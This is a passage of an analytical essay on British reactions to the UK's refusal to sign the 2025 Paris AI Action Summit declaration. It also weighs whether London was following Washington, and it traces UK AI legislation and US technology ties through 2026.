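The British and American institutes continued to work together after they were renamed. In December 2024, when both were still called AI safety institutes, they published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. In July 2026, as the AI Security Institute and CAISI, they jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber-attacks.

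## Criticism and support in Britain

Critics of the refusal to sign said it would damage Britain's reputation and that ministers had barely explained it, while one trade body welcomed it. Those who objected to the institute's new name worried mainly about bias. Most of these reactions came from charities, lawyers, academics and companies in the days after the summit. Political parties and newspaper columnists said much less.

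### Lost credibility

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact made the most widely reported criticism. In a press release of 11 February, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Dudfield said the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a world leader on safe and ethical AI. Dudfield did not explain how the damage would happen, but the likely reasoning is that Britain cannot give orders to other governments or to foreign AI companies, so it depends on their goodwill and respect for its judgment. Britain had asked other countries to sign its own declaration at Bletchley, and they might be less willing next time.

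Most of the press release was about AI-generated misinformation, a narrower problem. Dudfield complained that a "patchwork of policies" left technology companies to decide how to define, label and handle misleading content. The Paris statement at least mentions this danger, so Full Fact had a particular reason to want Britain to sign. But Britain could write rules on labelling whether it signed or not.

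Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in The Guardian that Britain's actions "go against the vital global governance that AI needs". But in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, she also criticised the declaration itself, saying it failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and offered no tools for holding technology companies to account. She saw a growing gap between the safety the public expected and what governments were doing to regulate, a point her institute had made to UKTN the day before.

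Marcus could, without contradiction, think the text too weak and still want Britain to sign it and argue for a better one. But her criticism was close to the government's, which makes it harder to present the refusal as a simple rejection of global governance.

Britain might also have lost some credibility by signing. Its reputation on AI came largely from its attention to extreme risks, which the Paris statement hardly mentioned. Transformer considered the summit a failure and called the British explanation "damning" for it. Britain's technical expertise did not depend on signing. In his commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Britain and the United States had the strongest expertise on the main security problems of AI, in their government institutes, universities and think tanks.

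This reply would be stronger if Britain had said what a good text would contain, and if it had not a year later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which offered even less on governance. Canada, Japan and Australia all signed in Paris without any obvious harm to their reputations.

The refusal probably did little lasting damage to Britain's reputation. Other governments kept working with the AI Security Institute, and Australia's equivalent signed an agreement with Britain in May 2026. Dudfield had warned only of a risk, and did so on the day of the refusal, before anyone could know how other countries would respond.

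Marcus later made an argument close to one the government could have used. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, she said that like-minded countries worried about unaddressed risks must find other forums to continue work on safety. She wanted them to share infrastructure for building and testing AI systems, much as countries have common standards for aircraft and medicines. Britain was well placed to do this because it already had a testing institute. In a written answer in March, Feryal Clark listed other international forums as evidence that Britain was still active, but she did not argue that they were better places for the work.

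Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for computing, also wanted Britain to lead. He told Computer Weekly that 88% of the technology experts BCS had surveyed the previous year thought it important for Britain to lead on global ethical standards for AI and similar technologies. He added that this could happen "through a declaration or not".

#### How much the signature mattered

Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, thought people were paying too much attention to the declaration. He acknowledged the refusals were a visible sign of tension, but told Computer Weekly that he judged such events by whether they led to "institutions, money, change and delivery". He was more impressed by France's funding for AI, the support for open-source tools and the detailed work on sharing public data. He expected diplomatic relations to improve as countries worked together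 on these projects.

The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green wrote in *Expert Comment* that the British and American refusals to sign were perhaps more significant than the declaration itself. They thought the leading democracies had failed in their responsibility to find a cooperative approach to regulation. Their criticism applies to more than Britain's decision, because the democracies would still have been divided if Britain had signed and the United States had not.

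Bracken's argument is only partly reassuring for Britain. Britain joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, one of the projects he praised. But Computer Weekly does not list Britain among the governments, including Germany, India, Kenya and Switzerland, that backed the Current AI foundation. If money and institutions matter more than declarations, Britain's absence from Current AI deserved at least as much attention as its missing signature, but the best-known British critics focused on the signature.

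### Complaints about the explanation

Some critics were more concerned with why Britain had not signed than with whether it should have. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, was not surprised that the United States refused, but could not tell why Britain did. She thought the government might object to a particular part of the text or might be "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

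Tennison may have said this before the government gave its two reasons. The Computer Weekly article that quoted her said that neither country had immediately explained its refusal, and included only Downing Street's early remark about national interests. But the magazine's later review, published long after No 10 had given the two reasons, didn't mention them. It quoted the same early remark and said that Britain's motives were "still not clear". The magazine's readers could easily have thought that Britain had given no specific reasons.

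The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* mentions both of the reasons Britain gave, but still warns that some people might see a refusal "without explaining clearly why" as undermining Britain's claim to set the standard for trustworthy AI. It connects this with Britain's record of leading the way at the Bletchley summit and in testing models, and with the scientific report that followed Bletchley, which had suggested that countries needed to work together to benefit from AI.

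The lawyers avoided saying that the damage had happened. They noted that Britain had just introduced a code of practice on AI cybersecurity and still promised binding rules for the most powerful systems. They suggested that the refusal might be more about "rhetoric and signals" to markets and trade partners than about a major shift in policy. If so, the government had a reason to keep its explanation vague, because a precise objection could have annoyed the EU or the United States, and it wanted good relations with both.

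This complaint is more convincing than the one about credibility, because even someone who thought Britain was right to refuse could agree with it. The government can fairly reply that negotiations are usually confidential and that its two reasons described real gaps in the text. It also explained more than Washington, which issued no official reasons. But confidentiality did not prevent ministers from naming the dangers they had in mind. Peter Kyle listed several in Munich three days later, and he could have said publicly in Paris that Britain wanted leaders to discuss them.

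#### Contrary reasons

The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, was more willing to accept the official account. It reported that Britain and the United States had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". On this reading, Britain found the text "too wishy-washy", while JD Vance had spent much of his speech attacking overly strict regulation.

This distinction is useful because many reports group the two countries together. If the magazine was right, France could not have satisfied both governments with the same changes. Clearer commitments on governance might have won over Britain but would probably have made the declaration even less attractive to the Trump administration. More text on national security might have been easier for both to accept, since Vance also warned about authoritarian governments using AI for military intelligence and surveillance.

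The evidence for this contrast between the British and American positions is fairly weak, however. The Law Gazette relied on one official British sentence and inferred the American position from a speech. It did not mention No 10's other explanation, about "opportunity and security", which sounds less like a request for stronger wording. It also made the declaration seem firmer than it was by quoting a demand for "a strong, inclusive global governance framework", which is not in the statement France published. A reader who thought the declaration contained those words would have struggled to understand Britain's complaint about governance.

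### Support from industry

The clearest support came from UKAI, a trade body for British businesses that work with AI. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that UKAI "cautiously welcomes" the refusal. Flagg agreed that environmental responsibility was important but questioned how to balance it with the industry's growing need for energy. UKAI hoped the government would explore "more pragmatic solutions" and keep opportunities to work closely with American partners.

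The government had given neither of these as its reason. It had not complained about the statement's passages on energy, and it had joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI. It had also denied that the decision was about the United States.

UKAI's support does not show that businesses found the government's two reasons convincing. A company worried about electricity for data centres could welcome the refusal without caring whether the text dealt properly with biological weapons. It might even have been disappointed if France had made the declaration clearer and tougher, as Britain wanted, because Britain would then have had less reason to reject a text that still called for sustainable AI.

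The difference also made the government's position harder to defend in public. UKAI welcomed the decision because it might please American partners, while ministers denied that America had anything to do with it, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt the denial. Flagg's remarks are good evidence of what part of the industry wanted, but they are poor evidence of the government's motives, because UKAI was describing what it hoped would follow from the decision and had no evident inside knowledge of how ministers had reached it.

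UKAI may also have expected too much from the refusal. The Paris statement set no limits on AI companies' energy use, so signing it would not have restricted data centres. No 10's remark about balancing opportunity with security was closer to the trade body's concerns, but "opportunity" could mean many things, including cheaper electricity or lighter regulation.

Pinsent Masons suggested that technology companies might also welcome "clear blue water" between Britain's approach to AI and the EU's, especially as the government was trying to persuade investors that Britain was an easy place to build and use AI. Refusing to sign could signal that difference, though signing would not have brought any EU rules into British law.

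Tech Monitor called reactions to the decision mixed and quoted Darren Thomson of Commvault, which sells data-protection software. Thomson warned that without robust regulation, countries risked building AI "on unstable foundations", and that innovation should not come at the expense of security. Thomson was arguing for stronger rules in general and did not say that Britain should have signed. The same article reported UKAI's point about energy but left out the trade body's remark about American partners, which made UKAI's case for the refusal look somewhat simpler than it was.

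Few people welcomed the refusal for the government's reasons, although several shared its worries. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, who had listed dangers that the "harder questions" might refer to, told Carroll that "bad things can happen" if countries race ahead without managing the risks together. He agreed that AI threatened security, but he wanted more cooperation. Max Tegmark, a US-based campaigner on AI risk, came closer to the government's position when he blamed the refusals on the text's weakness, but he was mainly asking for a better summit next time.

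### The political parties

Political parties made little criticism outside Parliament. The most relevant known statement, the Liberal Democrats' *AI summit* (2025), is dated 10 February, before Britain refused to sign. In it, the party's leader, Ed Davey, called it "deeply disappointing" that Keir Starmer was not in Paris. Davey wanted Britain to champion safe innovation by "taking our seat at the table and working with other countries", and worried about Elon Musk's influence on the Trump administration and the rise of Chinese AI companies.

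Davey criticised the prime minister, Keir Starmer, for his absence rather than for not signing the declaration. He also accused Starmer of missing a chance to support British technology businesses. The statement is weak evidence of what the party thought about the declaration, which France had not yet published.

There are no known party statements on the refusal from the Conservatives, the Greens or the Scottish National Party, and no known public comment from Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee. One Labour MP spoke anonymously to The Guardian about American influence. Individual politicians may have said more on social media or in local interviews, but no party seems to have campaigned on the refusal.

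The parties had some warning. According to UKTN, Politico had reported on 10 February, citing unnamed sources, that Britain would not sign. But they also had other news to consider. Donald Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium imports, which would affect Britain, and the BBC reported that the government did not plan to retaliate immediately. An opposition party that wanted to argue about Britain's relations with Washington could raise the tariffs, which mattered more directly to voters than the declaration.

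The Conservatives may also have held back because accusing Labour of wasting the leadership Rishi Sunak had built at Bletchley would have meant defending a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that many on the right disliked. This is only a guess, and it would not explain the Greens' silence. Most of the known party criticism came later, in questions from Liberal Democrat and Conservative members of the House of Lords.

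### The newspapers

British newspapers reported the refusal widely but seem to have published little opinion about it. No leading article or column judging the decision is known to have appeared in The Guardian, The Times, The Independent or The Telegraph. The Guardian's news report called the two refusals "a blow to hopes" for a joint approach to AI, and the Financial Times called them a "setback" to France's ambitions, according to The Week's *Paris AI Summit*. Both descriptions were about the effect on the summit, not whether Britain was right.

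Damian Collins, a former Conservative technology minister who had left Parliament in 2024, called Britain's refusal to sign a surprise in *What happened at the AI summit in Paris?*, a column for the pro-European weekly The New World. He wrote that "whatever the official reason", it looked like an attempt to show sympathy for Trump's enthusiasm for deregulation. He did not examine the two reasons the government gave.

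In the column, Collins worried mainly that Britain had no clear place in a debate between the United States and the EU. Britain was not bound by the EU's AI Act, so it had some freedom in how it dealt with developers, and its regulators had a tradition of agreeing safety standards with companies. But those companies would still have to follow EU law when they served European customers. Collins thought Britain could have been a balancing force and feared that it would become "adrift". Signing would not have solved that problem, since Britain would still have needed its own policy, but it might have made the country look less like a follower of Washington.

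On the left, Tax Research UK's blog post *An unholy alliance* (2025) accused Starmer of "pandering to Trump". The post quoted No 10's early remark about national interests and concluded that the government no longer considered sustainability to be in the national interest. That conclusion does not fit Britain's decision to join the sustainability coalition at the same summit.

The Week's later roundup of press opinion, *The AI arms race*, includes newspapers from Prague, Madrid and Luxembourg as well as the Financial Times. They argued about whether Europe should regulate AI or try to catch up with America and China. In the roundup, Politico's Pieter Haeck mentioned Britain only alongside the United States. He said both had refused to sign because the declaration demanded "open" and "inclusive" AI, a reason the British government had never given.

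## Whether London was following Washington

Many people assumed Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement because the United States had refused. No 10 denied this. There are three main explanations for the refusal, and each implies different things about what else Britain would have said and done.

The simplest explanation is that ministers knew or expected that Washington would refuse, and did not want to sign without it. Britain may instead have acted on its own security priorities, in which case it would have refused even if the United States had signed. Or both governments may have put economic growth first and reached the same decision separately.

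| Explanation | Reasons Britain would probably give | What Britain would probably do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the United States | Any reason that would not offend Washington | Follow the United States on decisions it cares about, and drop policies it dislikes |
| British security priorities | Gaps in the text on misuse and loss of control | Keep asking for security commitments, even when Washington objects |
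| Growth first in both countries | Wording that might put off investors | Prefer light regulation, starting before Donald Trump returned to office |

These explanations can be partly true together. A government that already wanted light regulation would need less persuading from Washington, for example.

### What the Americans wanted

American objections to the text were public before the summit ended. According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI, The Times reported on the first day that the United States had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The newspaper's report the next day, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, added that the Trump administration opposed the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed for similar language to be removed.

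An official from a signatory country who was at the talks gave the Financial Times a slightly different account, saying that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off (*US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). The newspaper pointed to the declaration's priority on "reinforcing international co-operation". All these accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent enough to show roughly what Washington disliked.

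France conceded very little of this. The final text still refers to sustainability, inclusion and two UN bodies. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the draft leaked in January, so France may not have removed anything on that subject at American request.

#### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the morning of 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the summit he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit. He thought conferences on new technology were often "too self-conscious, too risk averse".

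Vance made four main points. He said American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would support AI growth that created jobs for American workers.

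Vance also said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which he warned America "cannot and will not accept". His examples were European laws on online content and data protection. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought he was probably also referring to Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires internet companies to protect users from illegal and harmful material. If they were right, British ministers had a direct interest in how Washington saw them that week.

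Vance was hostile to safety as a reason for regulation, but not to security. His best-known line was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", which The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* put at the top of its transcript. But *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece by Hodges (2025), quotes him as acknowledging that not "all concerns about safety go out the window". Vance also included national security among the fields that AI would transform, and warned that authoritarian governments were using AI for military intelligence and surveillance.

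### The evidence for deference

Politico reported the day before Vance's speech that Britain would not sign. If that report was right, the speech cannot have decided the matter, although No 10 confirmed the refusal soon after Vance left the stage and The Guardian put this sequence in its subheading. American objections to the draft still could have decided it, because negotiators probably knew about them before the newspapers did. No 10 also had to say something on 11 February once France published the list of signatories, whatever its motive was. The timing that day is therefore poor evidence for any of the three explanations.

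Tariffs gave Britain a better reason to defer to Washington and may have influenced its decision, but on their own they do not explain why it behaved differently from other American allies. Trump had just decided to tax steel and aluminium imports, and ministers hoped to limit the damage. Signing a document that the White House disliked was unlikely to help. But Canada signed, even though Trump had announced tariffs of 25% on most Canadian goods ten days before the text came out and had then only postponed them. Japan and Australia also signed, though they too depended on American goodwill over trade and defence.

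#### The Labour MP's remark

A Labour MP told The Guardian anonymously that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". An early version of the story also quoted the MP as seeing a "real risk" that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would cut off the AI Safety Institute's access to their latest models, given how "hands-off" Trump was becoming. Later versions had only a shorter, general warning that American companies might stop engaging with British regulators.

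The longer version explains how the pressure could work. No law required companies to let the institute test new models before release, so it depended on their cooperation. Under Joe Biden, companies had reason to cooperate with government testing in both Britain and the US. If Washington stopped caring about such tests, a company could refuse Britain's requests with few consequences. Canada and Japan also had AI safety institutes, but neither had invested as much in testing, so losing companies' cooperation would have affected them less.

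The MP did not regard this as giving up on safety. The MP thought Britain could best get strong rules for frontier AI by building up its ability to regulate, rather than by trying to "push regulation" straight away. If the MP is right, Britain deferred to Washington partly to protect its own security work, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

But the MP was only giving an opinion about Britain's position, and did not claim to know why ministers refused to sign. It is also unclear why OpenAI or Anthropic would have punished Britain for signing a non-binding text, especially when Anthropic's chief executive was complaining that the summit had paid too little attention to safety.

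#### Kyle and No 10 on the American position

On 10 February, Peter Kyle called the United States an "unignorable force". The next day, the prime minister's spokesman said he was "not aware of the US reasons or position". City AM put the two remarks close together, and readers could easily conclude that one of them was untrue.

Kyle's and the spokesman's statements do not strictly contradict each other. Kyle was describing relations with the United States in general, and did not say that he had discussed the Paris text with American officials. The spokesman could truthfully have said that he did not know the American reasons for not signing, since he was briefing reporters at Westminster, not negotiating in Paris, and the US government had not yet published any official reasons.

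It is much harder to believe that nobody in the British government knew the American *position*. City AM noted that the American objections had become public before Kyle spoke to Politico. British officials had also worked on the same text for weeks, and a delegate from another country could describe the American objections to the Financial Times. The spokesman's answer was probably accurate only in a narrow sense, if at all.

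The evasiveness still does not show that Britain was following Washington. A government that had made its own decision would also have wanted to avoid discussing American motives, since any answer would have linked the two refusals. Evasiveness fits all three explanations, though it is slightly more likely if ministers had something awkward to hide.

#### "Too restrictive"

An anonymous quotation in the Financial Times may be better evidence against the official account. A person close to the British government suggested that the declaration's wording was "too restrictive". A government source told The Guardian nearly the opposite the same day, that the declaration was not strong enough on security.

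If the Financial Times's source was well informed, some people around the government objected to the statement for much the same reason as Vance objected to regulation. That would suggest that the UK was either deferring to Washington or shared its priority for growth, and would count against the security explanation. But a person "close to" a government may not work for it, and a two-word description is weak evidence. It is also a strange description of a text with no binding rules. The source may have been thinking of the passage on market concentration, or of how the statement might look to investors.

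### Where the two governments differed

If Britain had simply adopted American objections, it should have avoided the same subjects elsewhere. In most cases it did not.

| Subject of a reported American objection | What Britain did |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | Kyle warned three days later that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic |
| The environment | Joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which the United States did not |
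| Inclusion | Joined the summit's declaration on AI and gender |
| The UN and multilateralism | Complained that the text lacked clarity on global governance, after accepting both UN bodies in 2024 |

The table is evidence against the idea that Britain took its policy from Washington. It is weaker evidence against the idea that Britain avoided disagreeing with Washington only when people would notice. The leaders' statement was the summit's main document, and newspapers widely reported who had signed it, but few people noticed who had joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI.

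*France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Britain and the United States had refused to sign "for very different reasons". Caroli contrasted Britain's two official reasons with the reported American dislike of multilateralism, inclusivity and environmental language. But she took Britain's public explanation at face value, so her comparison cannot show whether it was sincere.

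#### The complaint about security

Britain's second reason for not signing appears to conflict with Vance's speech. Britain wanted the declaration to address the dangers of AI more fully, while Vance thought discussions at conferences already focused too much on danger. A government that wanted only to please Washington would have had little reason to make this complaint.

Even if Britain was following Washington, it had no reason to avoid citing "national security", which was about the least offensive reason it could have given. Vance had used the phrase himself. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wanted governments to return to extreme risks, thought that narrow work on safety and security would threaten Vance's policy less than broad social regulation would. If Britain declined to sign out of deference, ministers would still have been free to choose their own justification, and this one suited both British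 policy and American preferences. The choice of reason therefore supports the security explanation less than it first seems to.

Before he went to Paris, Kyle told The Guardian that western, liberal democracies should lead the race to develop AI, though he did not name China. This shows that ministers were already interested in security before 11 February. Kyle also largely agreed with the Trump administration on this, since Vance used part of his speech to warn other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. His view is therefore about equally consistent with deference to Washington and with Britain acting on its own priorities.

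Kyle's promises on regulation are better evidence of independence. On 10 February, The Times reported, he promised to keep Britain's online safety rules intact even if Washington objected. He also said that mandatory testing of AI models would go ahead and would cover American companies. This was very close to what Vance called "tightening the screws" the next morning. A minister mainly trying to please the Americans that week would have been unwise to say it. The promise on testing carries less weight now, though, because no testing law followed.

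#### A defence of Bletchley

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, who work on AI risk management, gave the most favourable reading of Britain's decision in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. They were dismayed by the summit, where banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and the programme left out companies' progress on their Seoul safety commitments. They counted the British refusal among the few hopeful signs because it "can be interpreted as willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy".

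Campos and Touzet relied on the government's two reasons and on Britain's continued funding for the AI Security Institute and for a programme at ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. The funding is good evidence that Britain still took extreme risks seriously, but it doesn't show why Britain didn't sign, because Britain could have signed and still funded the same work, as Canada and Japan did.

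Campos and Touzet also thought that Britain might use its safety expertise "as a competitive advantage in the AI race". On that reading, safety and growth were compatible, and a government could have rejected the text for the sake of both. They also imagined a British and European "AI risk management bloc", but refusing a statement that every EU member had just approved was unlikely to help create one. Britain endorsed an even vaguer declaration in New Delhi a year later, which makes it harder to argue that it was defending Bletchley when it refused to sign in Paris.

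### Growth before Trump

Tasioulas and his colleagues at Oxford thought the refusal appeared to come from both "strategic alignment with the US" and an existing preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. They did not say which mattered more, and offered no inside evidence for either. Their explanation is still plausible, because a government with that preference would have had to give up little to align with Washington.

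The Oxford academics also described a "Trump factor", in which the administration used tariff threats and its absence from joint projects to push others towards lighter rules. They saw its effect in the EU, which had just abandoned a planned law on liability for harm from AI. American pressure may well have changed European laws, but every EU member still signed the Paris statement.

Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke, researchers at the University of Manchester, put much more weight on domestic policy. In an article published by Queen Mary University of London, they rejected the "undeniably convenient narrative" that Britain had changed course to align with Trump. They describe British AI policy as moving back and forth between two approaches. By their account, Theresa May's government treated AI mainly as a source of growth, ministers under Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak became more concerned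 with its risks, and Labour then returned to something like May's approach.

Critch and Luke's best evidence is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which came out a week before Trump's inauguration. It described light regulation as a "source of strength" and advised Britain to keep its advantage over "more regulated jurisdictions". They also pointed to the removal of the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which the government saw as an obstacle to growth. Finally, they cited a warning by the government's science adviser that overregulating a fast-moving technology would kill it, which is almost the same argument Vance made in Paris.

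The timing supports the view that London was not following Washington. The AI Opportunities Action Plan appeared after Trump had won the election, so ministers could have been adjusting to him already, but Matt Clifford had started work on it months before the vote. In January, Keir Starmer promised a "distinctively British approach" to AI regulation, as the Law Gazette noted. Labour was already concerned that regulation might discourage investment before Vance made that argument.

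This explains Britain's attitude to regulation better than it explains the refusal to sign. France was at least as keen on growth, and used the summit to announce enormous investments. India and Japan wanted AI investment too. All three signed, because the declaration did not restrict companies and listed innovation among its aims. Critch and Luke describe the refusal as a rejection of the declaration's approach to regulation, but they do not discuss the two reasons the government gave or identify a passage that would have held back British growth.

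The government's priority for growth may have mattered less directly. If ministers saw little value in the statement, a small reason would have been enough for them not to sign. Matt Warman, a former Conservative digital minister who by then worked for the trade body UKAI, told The Times that Britain was right "to do all it can to attract American investment". The government might have agreed with him without any request from Washington. Critch and Luke concluded only that American pressure was not the *sole* cause.

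### What happened to the AI bill

The government's next decisions on regulation are a useful test, because a law requiring companies to submit their models for testing would have mattered far more to Washington than a summit statement. Two weeks after Kyle said mandatory testing would go ahead, newspapers reported that ministers were delaying the AI bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. Critch and Luke describe the delay as indefinite and mention the same explanation, along with the hope of avoiding tariffs.

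This is some of the best evidence that London deferred to Washington. Washington had reason to dislike the policy, and the change came soon after Vance publicly warned foreign governments against such policies. It also suggests that Kyle's show of independence on 10 February did not reflect a settled decision.

But the AI bill was already late. The King's Speech of July 2024, when Biden was still president, had promised it only in cautious terms, and six months later ministers had published nothing. Any government worried about growth would have found reasons to wait, so the delay also fits the growth explanation, although the reported reason for it favours the view that London was deferring to Washington.

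Ministers never formally abandoned the idea of an AI safety bill, and in July 2025 they still said they intended to legislate. No such bill had appeared by the start of 2026.

#### The bill under Burnham

There was still no bill after the change of prime minister in July 2026, but Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister in the Cabinet, did not rule one out. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

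Narayan was less encouraging at Labour's conference that autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without a licence, but this is different from a ban on training.

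The argument also leaves out nearly all the models British people use, because American and Chinese companies train them abroad. But it does not depend on American wishes, and if Narayan meant it, Britain had a domestic reason for not legislating.

On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that ministers would explore a narrower way to deal with AI risks, including loss of control, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. "We will legislate wherever necessary", Narayan said.

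Within days, according to Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government had proposed a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that did not comply. Smith criticised the clause for giving ministers very broad discretion with little time for debate, and said a developer could come within the bill if an energy company or data centre used its model.

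The clause is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain was simply following Washington. Vance had warned against this sort of pressure on American companies, and the British government proposed the clause while he was still in office. It fits the security explanation well, but it came from a different prime minister, after AI agents had attacked real organisations, so it is much better evidence of Britain's priorities in 2026 than of what Starmer's government wanted in Paris.

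The proposal did not satisfy Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 18 November, its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that Britain still had no "legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The report listed ten gaps, including a lack of legal powers to gain access to models and to halt their deployment. The AI Security Institute still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, as it had in February 2025, when the Labour MP worried about losing that cooperation.

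### Technology agreements with the United States

Sixteen days after the Paris summit, Starmer visited Trump at the White House. The two leaders agreed to work towards an economic agreement centred on advanced technology, and Starmer told reporters that their countries were taking up the opportunities of AI instead of over-regulating it. The remark was in line with Vance's views, but Starmer had made a similar case in his own January plan for AI, so it may show agreement rather than a concession.

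The visit shows that Britain had a motive to defer to Washington in February. Ministers were about to ask the new administration for help on trade and closer work on technology, so a public disagreement over AI would have been badly timed. But no known evidence links the Paris statement to the preparations for the visit.

The talks led to the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement that the two governments signed in September 2025 during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and provided for cooperation between the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. American companies announced large investments in Britain at the same time. The deal gave each explanation some support, because ministers had stayed on good terms with Washington, attracted investment and kept a place for security testing.

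By December 2025 the United States had suspended work on its technology agreement with Britain, reportedly because Britain would not give way on its digital services tax and food standards. Britain was evidently willing to put the agreement at risk to defend some policies, so if it deferred to Washington on AI, it did so selectively. Unlike the Paris statement, the tax and the food standards involved money or strong public opinion.

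### Access to American models in 2026

The Labour MP's concern arose again in a more serious form on 23 June 2026, when the Conservative Lord Markham told the House of Lords that the United States had recently restricted foreign nationals' access to certain advanced AI models. He asked what the government was doing to keep Britain's access reliable. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, described plans for "sovereign capability", including a hardware plan and a fund for British AI companies, according to Hansard. She did not mention any discussions with Washington about the restrictions.

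Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour peer, then said that international agreements depended on China and on the Americans, who preferred to lead the world rather than accept international rules. He asked whether Britain would build an independent AI of its own. Lloyd mentioned support for a series of frontier models that are not language models. These would not replace the American systems that most British companies use.

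It is not entirely clear how regulation affects access to AI models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU's higher figure is what one would expect, since the EU has an AI Act and Britain does not. But the gap is small, and developers delayed or withheld some models in Britain even without such a law. Other rules or ordinary business decisions may explain much of the delay.

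British ministers nevertheless began to give access as a reason for not regulating. On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law to make them go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He feared that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it took a legal step (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Reynolds also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, although only seven weeks earlier ministers had proposed powers to require tests.

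Officials also feared that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American tools, Constantin wrote, citing The Guardian. The anonymous MP had said almost the same about the institute 22 months before. Byrne disagreed and argued that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Companies want British customers, so they would also lose something if they withheld their models.

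Reynolds's interview makes the MP's account of British policy more believable, because it shows that dependence on American models can restrain a British government even when ministers want to reduce AI's risks. It does not prove that the same fear kept Britain from signing in Paris, since a testing law would impose duties on companies and the Paris statement imposed none. American restrictions on foreign users had also made the danger far more concrete by 2026 than it was when Kyle went to the summit.
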